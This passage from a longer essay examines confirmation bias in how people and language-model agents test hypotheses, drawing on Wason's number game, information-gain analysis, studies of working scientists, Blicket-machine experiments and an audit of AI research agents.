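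Klayman and Ha also analyse tests that start from the result, in which the agent checks whether an input known to trigger the target fits the hypothesis. The chance that the hypothesis fails the test is P(not H | T). For the "dog OR car" neuron, 50 of the 100 triggering images are cars, so the chance is 50%, compared with 5.3% for a random negative test. For "poodle", it is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

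Looking at exemplars is a test of this kind, but the top 15 may all show dogs. If the agent instead drew 15 images at random from all those that trigger the "dog OR car" neuron, the chance of seeing no cars would be below 1 in 30,000. This check would not expose the leash neuron, since every image that triggers it contains a dog. An agent that also tests dogs it chooses itself can catch both errors, but it needs a dataset, which an agent that can only send inputs to a hidden function doesn't have.

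### Choosing a test by what it would settle

An agent that already suspects cars can test a car instead of sampling at random. Expected information gain measures how useful such a test is. The agent assigns a probability p to each hypothesis, and its uncertainty in bits is U = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and four give 2 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty remaining after the result.

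Suppose the hypotheses "dog" and "dog OR car" are equally likely. Both predict a high activation for a dog, so testing a dog provides 0 bits of information about which is correct. Only "dog OR car" predicts a high activation for a car without a dog, so either result of that test eliminates one hypothesis and provides 1 bit.

The same calculation works for longer lists. The next table uses four equally likely hypotheses: "dog", "dog OR car", "dog, only if a leash is present" and "animal".

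| Test picture | Hypotheses that predict a high activation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a leash | All four | 0 bits |
| Dog running free | All except the leash hypothesis | 0.81 bits |
| Parked car, no animals | "Dog OR car" | 0.81 bits |
| Horse beside a parked car | "Dog OR car" and "animal" | 1 bit |

Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, show that the best test is one for which half of the remaining hypotheses predict a yes. The horse beside the car splits the four hypotheses this way. If the activation is high, testing a car alone will then separate "dog OR car" from "animal". If it is low, testing a dog running free will separate the other two. The agent therefore needs only two tests if one of the four hypotheses is true. But if the neuron responds to dogs and wheels, the same two tests lead to "dog OR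 car", and the agent has no reason to doubt it.

The calculation covers only hypotheses the agent has listed. If "dog" is the only one, the agent is already certain, and every test has an expected gain of zero. If the agent adds "animal" and the leash hypothesis, testing a car still has an expected gain of zero because all three hypotheses predict a low activation, even though a car would reveal a "dog OR car" neuron.

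Navarro and Perfors use this limitation to defend positive testing. Suppose there are 100 possible hypotheses, each fits 5% of inputs, and the agent has thought of only one. A random input will fit about five hypotheses. An input chosen to fit the agent's own hypothesis will fit about six, which is slightly closer to the ideal even split of 50. This advantage disappears once the agent has listed all the other hypotheses.

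This defence is weaker for an agent that has already seen exemplars. In its simplest form, the calculation treats the predictions of different hypotheses as independent. But after several dog exemplars, almost every surviving hypothesis predicts that the neuron fires for dogs, so another ordinary dog eliminates very few of them. Navarro and Perfors mention evidence that people do better when they first try to confirm a hypothesis and later try to refute it. The same order makes sense for the agent, which could test a few varied dogs, in case the neuron fires only when a leash is present, and then test things other than dogs.

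Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, give a stronger proof in favour of positive testing. They prove that when each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing one's own prediction is optimal both for information gain and for the chance of refuting the hypothesis. The proof does not cover a hypothesis about a neuron, because such a hypothesis allows thousands of different inputs.

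### Giving a language model explicit rivals

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a program that keeps a list of rival hypotheses and uses it to choose experiments. They tested it on Zendo, a game in which the player builds scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. The player sees one scene that obeys the rule, runs seven experiments and then judges eight new scenes, half of which obey it.

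The program keeps a pool of possible rules written in English. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo revises the rules that fit the results worst, while the program leaves the best ones unchanged.
2. GPT-3.5 translates each rule into code, so that the program can compute what the rule predicts for any scene.
3. The program weights the rules by how well they fit all the results so far, with a mild preference for shorter rules.
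4. A language model proposes experiments that would support or refute each rule, and the program runs the one with the highest expected information gain.

With experiments chosen in this way, the program scored 6.55 out of 8. It scored 5.84 with random experiments and 4.72 when the language model picked them itself. Guessing would score 4, and human players averaged 5.26. The language model had the rival rules in its prompt when it chose, so having a list of rivals was not enough for it to choose good experiments.

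Piriyakulkij and colleagues also replaced the language model's proposed scenes with random ones. When the program chose the best of ten scenes, it scored 6.55 whether they were random or proposed by the model. Most of the benefit therefore came from working out and comparing what each rule predicted. These scores come from 2024 models and rules about blocks, so a 2026 model might choose better experiments without help.

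Nobody can write most neuron labels, such as "dog's face", as a few lines of code. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty with a shopping assistant that must find out which product a customer wants, so they had a language model estimate how well each product fitted the customer's answers. The assistant asked more informative questions than a language model working from a prompt alone.

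The follow-up also suggests that fixation is linked to having fewer rival hypotheses. In a task about number categories, people who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30", even when later examples pointed to multiples of three. They did so more when they also had to memorise other numbers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect of the memory task by cutting their program's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20. But even a larger pool is finite, and the program computes information gain only over the hypotheses in it, so if none of them mentions cars, it has no basis for preferring a car as a test.

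### Refutation or probability?

The falsificationist view starts from a logical difference between proof and refutation. No number of dog examples that activate a unit can prove that it responds only to dogs, but one car that activates it can refute that hypothesis, if the results are reliable. Popper (1957), in *Science*, argued that anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory. He thought that confirmations should count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory one would have expected a different result.

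Popper recalls describing a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases in the same way, so that they added little support for the theory. Similarly, a hundred pictures of leashed dogs would give an agent little evidence about whether a network is responding to the dogs or the leashes.

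Popper's view does not require negative tests. His example of a good test is the 1919 eclipse expedition, which was a positive test because it looked for a shift in starlight that Einstein's theory predicted. It was risky because people before Einstein would have expected a different result. Popper objected to theories that no result could contradict and to reinterpreting a theory whenever it failed. No result could contradict a label such as "outdoor scenes and related things", and an agent reinterprets a failed hypothesis when it explains away a car's high activation by adding an exception to "dog".

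The best argument for this view, at least for interpretability agents, comes from Wason. He points out that one can try to refute a rule without having another to replace it. An agent whose only hypothesis is "dog" can still test something that isn't a dog, even though information gain computed over that one hypothesis gives it no reason to.

A Bayesian can reply that aiming to refute a hypothesis doesn't determine which test to run. A lake, a spoon and a parked car are all possible counterexamples to the hypothesis "dog". To choose the car, the agent needs some idea of which rival hypotheses are likely.

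Results are also rarely conclusive. Suppose an image generator adds a dog to one in twenty pictures that should not contain one. About 5% of negative tests will then fail even if "dog" is correct, which is close to the 5.3% that cars cause in the 1,000-image example. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases. For either kind of test, the expected change in the agent's confidence is

2(z − ε) · P(the hypothesis is the best possible),

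where z is the failure rate that the agent expects and ε is the rate that would remain even with the best possible hypothesis. The agent should choose the kind of test for which z is furthest above ε. Passing a test counts as evidence too. When z is above one half, a pass changes the agent's confidence more than a failure does, because the agent expected the hypothesis to fail.

Popper would probably accept that last point, since an unexpected pass is what he means by a successful risky prediction. The harder disagreement is about rival hypotheses that nobody has thought of. A Bayesian agent can allow for them by reserving some probability for "dog and something else". Suppose it gives this 20% and "dog" 80%, and assumes that the unknown part would respond to 5% of pictures without dogs. Testing another dog picture then yields 0 bits of information, while testing a random picture without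 a dog yields about 0.02 bits. This small gain favours looking beyond dogs, as Wason also advises. An agent that reserves no probability for unknown rivals loses this reason to look further, so the falsificationist criticism of it is fair.

### When to call a run biased

A forum post, *Is the confirmation bias really a bias*, argues that you have to know what the best search would have been before you can call a search biased. With limited time and resources, the best strategy may include looking for confirmation. It is therefore reasonable to call an agent's run biased if a clearly more informative experiment was possible with similar time and resources, and the agent had enough information to know this.

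The second part matters because researchers who planted a "dog OR car" neuron know that cars are important, while the agent doesn't. Suppose all its exemplars show dogs and it has no dataset. It tests several kinds of dog, then twenty unrelated objects, none of them a car, and answers "dog". The answer is wrong, and the agent may have needed more tests, but its choice of tests was reasonable. If one exemplar had shown a car and no dog, the agent would have had a good reason to test another car, and testing a dozen more dogs instead would have counted as bias.

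GPT-4's run on the road-transport function meets both conditions. The low score for "train" was a reason to test a second railway word, which would have taken no more effort than testing "submarine" and was more likely to change the answer.

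## What does confirmation bias look like in human scientists?

Most of the students in Wason's 1960 experiment tested their ideas badly, because a more informative test was always available and would have taken no extra effort. Wason saw 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He gave each student the numbers 2, 4, 6, said that they fitted a simple rule, and asked the student to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers. The student wrote a reason beside each set, and Wason said whether the set fitted the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

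Students were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, Wason told them so, and they carried on until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes. One 19-year-old took 17 minutes and five announcements:

| Triples she tested | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Start anywhere and add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | The middle number is the average of the other two |
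| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
| 12 8 4 (did not fit) | Add the same number each time |
| 1 4 9 | Any three numbers in order of size (correct) |

Her second, third and fourth rules are almost the same rule in different words. Three students repeated a rule in this way, and three reworded a rejected rule without first trying another triple. Wason suspected that they mistook a new description for a new idea, and he compared them to people who blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent similarly kept rewriting its explanation without running another experiment.

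Of the 29 students, six announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 found the rule on their second attempt, and according to Jhaveri and colleagues, 21 of the 29 eventually found it. The students who were right the first time had tested an average of 8 triples before announcing, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any triple that conflicted with a reason they had written down. In 18 cases, the reason for the first triple reappeared as all or part of the announced rule.

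That looks like fixation, one-sided testing and premature stopping together, although Wason's instructions encouraged the early stopping. He had asked for as few triples as possible, and a wrong announcement lost students only a little time, so they could test a guess by announcing it. Wason thought this unlikely, since a well-chosen triple would have tested the guess just as easily. A wish to be quick also doesn't explain why the triples were so alike.

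### What the ratios measure

The mean ratio of incompatible to compatible triples (I:C) was 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Wason compared each written reason with its own triple and every later one, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues compare each test with the model's guess at that moment.

A 25-year-old who got the rule right on her first try tested nine triples, and all nine fit the reasons she wrote beside them. Her ratio is 0 if each triple is compared only with its own reason. Wason also compared triples with earlier reasons, which puts her ratio above 2, because later triples such as 1, 17, 23 conflict with early reasons such as "even numbers increasing in two's". Wason's ratio therefore partly measures how readily students dropped their early ideas, and it is not on the same scale as the ratios that Jhaveri and colleagues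 report for language models.

The reason a student writes down may also differ from what the student was trying to find out. Wetherick raised an objection of this kind in 1962, which Nickerson (1998) describes in *Confirmation Bias*. A student who tests 3, 5, 7 may hope to confirm "increasing by two", or may want to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood the idea of falsification but many did not. Klayman and Ha later argued that positive testing is often a sensible strategy, a criticism that applies even to students who did mean to confirm their guesses.

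### One name for three biases

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for at least three things: searching for evidence one-sidedly, interpreting the same evidence differently depending on what one believes, and remembering evidence as more favourable than it was. Nickerson's definition covers the first two, and his review also includes an example involving memory.

Wason's experiment is about how people search for evidence. His yes-or-no answers left the students little to interpret, and he had them keep a written record so that memory would not affect the result.

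In an experiment that Nickerson describes, Darley and Gross studied how people interpret evidence that they did not choose. Two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. One group believed that the child came from a wealthy background and judged her above her grade level, while the other believed that she came from a poor one and judged her below it.

Nickerson explains one common error of interpretation with the likelihood ratio,

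P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

which compares how probable an observation D is if the hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false. When the ratio is 1, the observation says nothing about H. People often consider only the top half. In experiments with bags of coloured beads, drawing a bead could raise people's confidence in their hypothesis even when that colour was equally likely under the alternative.

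Confirmation bias can distort memory. Nickerson cites Deanna Kuhn's work with children and young adults, who tended to recall their theories and the evidence she had shown them as agreeing better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence and others the theory.

Nickerson also distinguishes motivated from unmotivated bias. Wason's students favoured "add two each time" even though they had nothing to gain from it. Scientists who have published a theory have much more to lose if it is wrong.

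### Scientists and students on invented problems

Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1977), in *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment*, gave people a computer-controlled world with its own laws. Participants first formed a hypothesis about those laws. They then chose between pairs of settings, one that would probably confirm their hypothesis and one that would let them test an alternative. Their search for evidence was biased, in that they mostly failed to choose the second kind, but when a result plainly contradicted their hypothesis, they rejected the hypothesis.

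The same researchers published a harder version in 1978, in which participants fired objects across a screen to work out the laws governing the objects' motion. After ten hours, nobody had found the laws. This time participants often kept running the same tests even after a result refuted their hypothesis, possibly because they had no other hypothesis. Since nobody solved the problem, the experiment can't show whether better testing would have led to success.

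Unlike the previous two experiments, *Psychology of the scientist* (Mahoney and DeMonbreun, 1977) tested trained scientists. It compared 30 scientists with PhDs to 15 conservative Protestant ministers on a problem-solving task, with particular interest in how often each group designed experiments to confirm a hypothesis rather than refute it. The scientists did not reason significantly better than the ministers, and they began speculating sooner and ran fewer experiments per hypothesis.

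This evidence about search suggests that scientific training does not remove the habit. It is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good, because a study with groups of 30 and 15 has an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference, of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The invented problem also kept scientists from using their knowledge of their own fields. Guessing early does no harm if enough tests follow, but the scientists also ran fewer tests.

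### The Apollo scientists

Ian Mitroff interviewed more than 40 scientists working on the Apollo moon missions four times each over three years, between landings. His best-known account of the interviews is the 1974 book *The Subjective Side of Science*. In an earlier report, *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, he says he wanted to find scientists who had a favourite theory of the moon and would keep it whatever the rocks showed.

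He asked the scientists which of their colleagues were most committed to their theories, and they named the same three people again and again. They also rated these three as the most creative scientists in the programme, and as biased, aggressive and rigid. According to their peers, the three hardly changed their positions in three years, during which several missions returned with new data.

Almost all the scientists laughed at the idea of the unbiased observer. One said that most of his colleagues had theories and looked for data to support them, which is biased search. He also described biased interpretation: "you put less priority on a piece of data that goes against you". He thought reputable scientists did this without being aware of it.

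These are opinions about colleagues, many of whom were rivals, and Mitroff's report does not compare the three scientists' beliefs with what the moon data justified. Scientists who seem immovable in public may also have more doubts in private. One scientist told Mitroff that the statements you make in public are stronger than what you believe, because nobody listens to neutral ones.

### Molecular biologists and unexpected results

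In *How scientists think*, Kevin Dunbar describes a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. He recorded scientists reasoning in their weekly meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after. He preferred recordings to opinions and recollections, partly because the scientists often couldn't remember how their own ideas had developed. These lapses show that memory is unreliable, but not that it favours a theory. None of these studies of working scientists tests biased memory directly.

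Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings from three laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, 223 of which contradicted the scientists' predictions. The researchers recorded how the scientists explained these unexpected results, and what they said when the same result came up again.

| Unexpected result | Blamed the method | Looked to the theory |
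|---|---|---|
| First time (223 results) | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After it recurred (84 results) | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

When an unexpected result first appeared, the scientists nearly always protected the theory, for example by suspecting that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. When the result recurred, most of their explanations involved revising the theory. The bias here was in how they interpreted results, and more evidence reduced it. After an expected result, they usually went straight to the next planned experiment, so a faulty method that happened to produce the predicted result could go unnoticed.

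To study interpretation under controlled conditions, Fugelsang and colleagues showed 32 people data on whether a red pill made patients happy. The computer chose the data, so biased search could play no part. Some participants' instructions gave a plausible reason for the pill to work, such as an effect on serotonin, and others an implausible one, such as an effect on bacteria unrelated to mood. Every participant saw all the versions. The strength of the data was the difference between two probabilities,

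P(happy | red pill) − P(happy | blue pill),

which was 0.7 in the strong condition and 0.3 in the weak one. On a scale from 1 to 5, strong data raised participants' belief in the pill by 2.03 points more than weak data when the explanation was plausible, but by only 1.27 points more when it was implausible. The gap narrowed as participants saw more patients.

Some of this is sensible, because an unlikely claim needs more evidence. Participants were slow to accept an effect they had no reason to expect, but they also gave up on the plausible pill quickly when the data were weak, which people simply defending a theory would not do.

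### In defence of stubbornness

Persistence can keep scientists from abandoning a good theory because of bad data. Suppose a biologist is 90% sure of a theory, and faults in the method reverse the results of 30% of experiments, whichever theory is true. By Bayes' rule, one unexpected result should lower her confidence to about 79%, a second to 62% and a third to 41%. She is right to keep the theory after the first unexpected result and to doubt it after the third. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If the same broken incubator spoiled all three experiments, the repeats are much weaker evidence against the theory.

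The laboratory figures partly support this defence. The scientists followed up 154 of the 223 surprises, and only 84 recurred, so a scientist who revised the theory after every unexpected result would often have been responding to an error. Still, the scientists seem to have blamed the method too readily at first. They did so for 88% of surprises. Even if the method was at fault in all 70 cases that did not recur, and in the 33 recurring cases where they still blamed it, that is 103 of 154, or 67%. They also did not follow up the other 69 surprises, so in those cases their early scepticism amounted to ignoring the result.

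Several of the Apollo scientists defended commitment on other grounds, telling Mitroff that without it nobody would have the energy for such difficult work. One said that science needs people to argue each side, because otherwise some arguments would never be heard. On this view, a biased scientist does little damage because opponents will look for counterexamples. Mitroff agrees that science advances through this kind of contest, but concedes that many of the scientists' reasons may be rationalisations.

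Dunbar saw this kind of correction on a smaller scale at laboratory meetings. Colleagues questioned the presenter's results and proposed other hypotheses, often forcing the presenter to rethink. One discovery happened during a meeting he was recording. But members of a laboratory may share a favourite theory, and their questions don't always lead to correction.

Mitroff's interviews have a similar limitation, because they show that scientists argued fiercely and thought this useful, but not that the arguments brought the field closer to the truth. The defence also depends on having opponents who hold different views and can check the evidence. An interpretability agent that works alone has no such opponents, so if it stops at "dog", no rival will test a car.

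### Remedies scientists proposed for themselves

Long before these experiments, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that scientists who think of an explanation begin to love it as a parent loves a child, and then look for facts that support it. He proposed that they think of every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them all together, which he thought would make them less likely to favour one.

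Chamberlin saw a second advantage in considering several hypotheses, because scientists who find one cause tend to stop looking, even when several causes acted together. His example was the Great Lakes basins, which different geologists attributed to old river valleys, glaciers or movements of the earth's crust. He thought that all three had played a part. An investigator who expects a single answer can make the same mistake with a "dog OR car" neuron by stopping at "dog", which is correct but incomplete.

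The biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964):

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out one or more of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain.

Platt also suggested asking any scientist who presents a theory what experiment could disprove it. He believed that fields such as molecular biology had advanced so quickly because their scientists worked this way.

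He mainly cited successful examples, which can't show how often the method fails or how well other methods would have done. The third step is also harder than it sounds. In the molecular biology laboratories that Dunbar later recorded, more than half the results were unexpected, and the scientists usually had to repeat an experiment before they could tell whether the theory or the method was wrong. Both remedies, like a calculation of expected information gain, cover only the hypotheses that someone has thought of.

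Advice on how to test hypotheses may not be enough to change what people do. In the 1978 experiment with moving objects, teaching some participants to test hypotheses properly made almost no difference. Later psychologists built the advice into the task, for example in the dual-goal and think-in-opposites instructions that Jhaveri and colleagues adapted for language models.

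## Do language models show the same pattern as people?

When language models play Wason's number game, they mostly propose triples that fit their current guess at the rule, as most of his students did. Jhaveri and colleagues measured this in April 2026, using models from 2024 and 2025. Each game starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a new triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule.

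In one published example, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, is told that both fit the hidden rule, and repeats its guess. Neither test could expose the mistake, because both triples fit the guess as well as the rule. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have exposed it in one round, because that triple fits the rule but not the guess. So would 2, 5, 5, a positive test that breaks the rule because 5 is odd.

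The researchers sorted 16 hidden rules into four groups and chose starting triples that fit all four rules in a group, so every game had plausible rivals to the hidden rule. For example, −1, −81, −91 fits "all end with 1", "all negative", "descending" and "the third number is the smallest". Each group had five starting triples, and each model played 80 games, one for each pairing of a triple with a rule from its group.

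To calculate the I:C ratio, the researchers had a language model turn each guess into a short Python function, then ran the function on the triple that the player tested next. The output showed whether the test was positive or negative. They totalled each kind over all 80 games and divided one total by the other. In games that the player solved, they counted only the tests before its first correct guess. One researcher checked 200 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

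The table shows the results with Wason's instructions and no advice on how to test. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Thinking mode | First guess right | Right by the end | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 1% | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 18% | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 23% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 5% | 21% | 0.37 |
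| GPT-4o | No | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 9% | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 13% | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 15% | 41% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | Yes | 8% | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 11% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 9% | 73% | 0.66 |

Jhaveri and colleagues count these as eleven models, but only eight are distinct, because three appear twice. Every ratio is below 1, so every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro ran about three positive tests for every two negative ones.

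GPT-4o learned the least from its tests. It found the rule in nine games, each time with its first guess, before it had tested anything. In each of the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests without finding the rule. About one in five of those tests was negative.

Gemini's 73% isn't comparable to the 21 of 29 students who eventually found Wason's rule, though the proportions are close. Wason told his students when a rule they announced was wrong, whereas the models weren't told whether their guesses were right. The students also all faced the same rule.

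### Does positive testing cause the failures?

Jhaveri and colleagues found that models with higher ratios solved more games, both with and without thinking mode. But their analysis includes runs in which they told the models how to test. In the eleven baseline runs alone, the correlation between ratio and success is only about 0.3. The correlation is about 0.9 among the six thinking models, and excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowers it to about 0.6.

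Results from the Qwen3 models suggest that positive testing alone does not explain failure. Switching on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller models changed in the same direction. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helped in some way other than by reducing confirmation bias. It may have helped the models make better guesses or draw better conclusions from each result.

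Running many negative tests also did not guarantee success. Qwen3-14B without thinking had the highest ratio in the table, but it found the rule in only four of the 66 games where its first guess was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower ratio and found the rule in 51 of 73 such games.

Comparing games played by the same model gives mixed results too. Gemini's ratio was 0.85 in the games it solved and 0.56 in those it didn't, and QwQ-32B's was 0.66 and 0.31. But in four of the ten baseline runs where this comparison is possible, the ratio was higher in the unsolved games. A low ratio could also be a result of failure rather than a cause, because a model stuck on a wrong guess may keep repeating similar positive tests until round 45, and all of these count toward the ratio.

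The choice of rules also matters. Of the 16 hidden rules, 13 fit more than a tenth of all triples in the range used, from −99 to 100. Negative tests work better for rules that broad, because wrong guesses about them are often too narrow. The other three rules, "all end with 1", "all prime" and "all cubes", each fit at most one triple in 500. If the hidden rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "descending", almost any positive test will refute the guess.

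All six thinking models did best on the group of rules that includes these three narrow ones. Gemini solved 92% of those games but only 40% of the games about positive and negative signs. This is consistent with positive testing working better on narrow rules, although rules such as "all end with 1" may just be easier to spot. Many neurons respond to only a small share of inputs, so the number game could overstate how much positive testing would hurt an interpretability agent's performance.

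The ratio also depends on how broad the model's guesses are. If a model tested random triples while guessing "all end with 1", only one test in 1,000 would be positive, for a ratio of 999. If it guessed "at least one is odd", seven in eight would be positive, for a ratio of 0.14. A low ratio is therefore much stronger evidence of one-sided testing when the guesses are narrow than when they are broad.

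Another possible explanation is that successful models happen to prefer the kinds of rule the researchers chose. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of 12 rules that fit the starting triple and told them that all 12 were equally likely. Each game allowed only five guesses and four tests. A higher ratio still went with more success, but the correlation was a modest 0.34. The models solved 69% to 79% of these games, though picking five different rules from the list at random would solve 42%.

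The ratios in this version were much higher, and Qwen3-32B ran as many negative tests as positive ones. The list may have helped by showing the model some rival hypotheses to test. But the games were also too short for a stuck model to run dozens of positive tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Changing how models test gives better evidence of whether one-sided testing causes failure. Prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised average success from 42% to 56%, but they may have changed more than the models' choice of tests. The baseline results support the weaker claim that one-sided testing is common in these models and probably contributes to failure on broad rules.

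### Finding what switches on a machine

Developmental psychologists designed the Blicket test to study how children work out causes. The player sees several objects and a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The machine may need only one blicket (an OR rule) or all of them together (an AND rule). The player tries different combinations and then says which objects are blickets.

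Jhaveri and colleagues used four or eight objects, two or three of them blickets. They added a third rule, under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine to activate it. Models played 192 games, again with 45 rounds of guessing and testing, and had to name both the blickets and the rule.

| Model | Success, no thinking | I:C ratio, no thinking | Success, thinking | I:C ratio, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
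| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 0.36 | 32% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 0.55 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 1.00 | 57% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 78% | 0.82 | 41% | 0.43 |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | not tested | 80% | 0.89 |

DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, so the fourth row compares closely related models. In that row and the Qwen3-32B row, the ratio roughly halved with thinking and success fell. Across the models, higher ratios also went with higher success. So the link between testing and success looks stronger here than in the number game, although Qwen3-14B again did better in the mode with the lower ratio.

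The ratio is harder to interpret in this game. Suppose a model guesses "A or B" when the truth is "A and B". Putting only A on the machine is a positive test, and it refutes the guess. If the model guesses "A and B" when the truth is "A or B", the same test is negative. An agent choosing between these two rules should therefore test A alone whichever one it believes, but under the ratio this would count as one-sided testing in the first case and good practice in the second.

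GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, studied a different error in this game, a preference for OR rules. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), their agents reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules, which resembles adults' behaviour more than young children's. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children explored about equally under both rules, averaging 12.45 actions under AND and 12.39 under OR.

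This preference concerns which hypothesis the player starts with rather than how the player tests it, so it isn't quite confirmation bias. It could still lead to fixation if an agent keeps looking for the one object that works alone.

Earlier evidence that adults struggle with AND rules came from experiments in which they watched a fixed series of tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults choose their own tests and decide when to stop, and gave six language models the same kind of task. Two of the four objects mattered, and adults and models succeeded only if they identified exactly those two and chose the right rule.

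| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

People and models both did worse on AND rules than on OR rules, but the size of the gap varied widely. GPT-5 failed only twice and beat the average adult. DeepSeek-Reasoner never missed an OR rule but failed on two thirds of the AND rules. Each model's 24 games were six arrangements repeated four times, at a setting that makes its answers nearly the same each time. The percentages are therefore less precise than 24 independent games would give.

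Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the best human players searched more efficiently than any model. This comparison favours the people, because it sets six players per rule, chosen for their performance, against a model's average. The full group of adults who solved the AND rule averaged 11.2 tests, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5.

Some of the gap between the rules arises because testing one object at a time is less informative under an AND rule, not because of bias. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, or 32 hypotheses. If a single object switches the machine on, nine hypotheses remain and the player gains log₂(32/9), or about 1.8 bits. If the machine stays off, 23 remain and the player gains only 0.5 bits. Under an AND rule with two blickets, a single object never switches the machine on, so the player always gets the less informative result.

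Starting with two objects is better because 15 hypotheses predict that the machine will switch on and 17 predict that it won't, so either result provides about 1 bit of information. A player who tests objects one at a time therefore tests inefficiently under an AND rule, even with no preference between the rules.

Models don't share every human bias about causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. Once the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely, but people tend to adjust too little. They also tend to treat the two causes as related. Most of the models showed neither tendency and followed rules more strictly than people did. The models judged probabilities and didn't choose any tests, so this result doesn't conflict with the findings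 on one-sided testing. But it means one similarity between people and models is a poor reason to expect others.

### Research with no answer key

Hidden rules and blickets are much simpler than a neural network. An August 2026 audit by Fei, Liu and colleagues, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested newer models on longer work. They gave eight agents 100 research tasks based on published papers, in fields from biology to geophysics. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent received the background and an unresolved question, but not the paper's method or result. It had to form a hypothesis, run an investigation on a computer, write a report and review its own work.

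A separate agent then judged each of the 800 runs by reading the logs, code and data as well as the report. It matched the problems it found to a list of 45 failure patterns. One pattern is confirmation bias, which Fei and colleagues define as focusing only on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counterevidence. The judge found clear confirmation bias in 258 runs, or 32%, and less certain cases in another 162.

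The number of clear cases per 100 runs ranged from 24 for GPT-5-mini to 42 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 had 37 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 31. If all eight agents had the same underlying rate of 32%, chance alone would produce a spread of about this size, so these results are not good evidence that any agent is less biased than the others.

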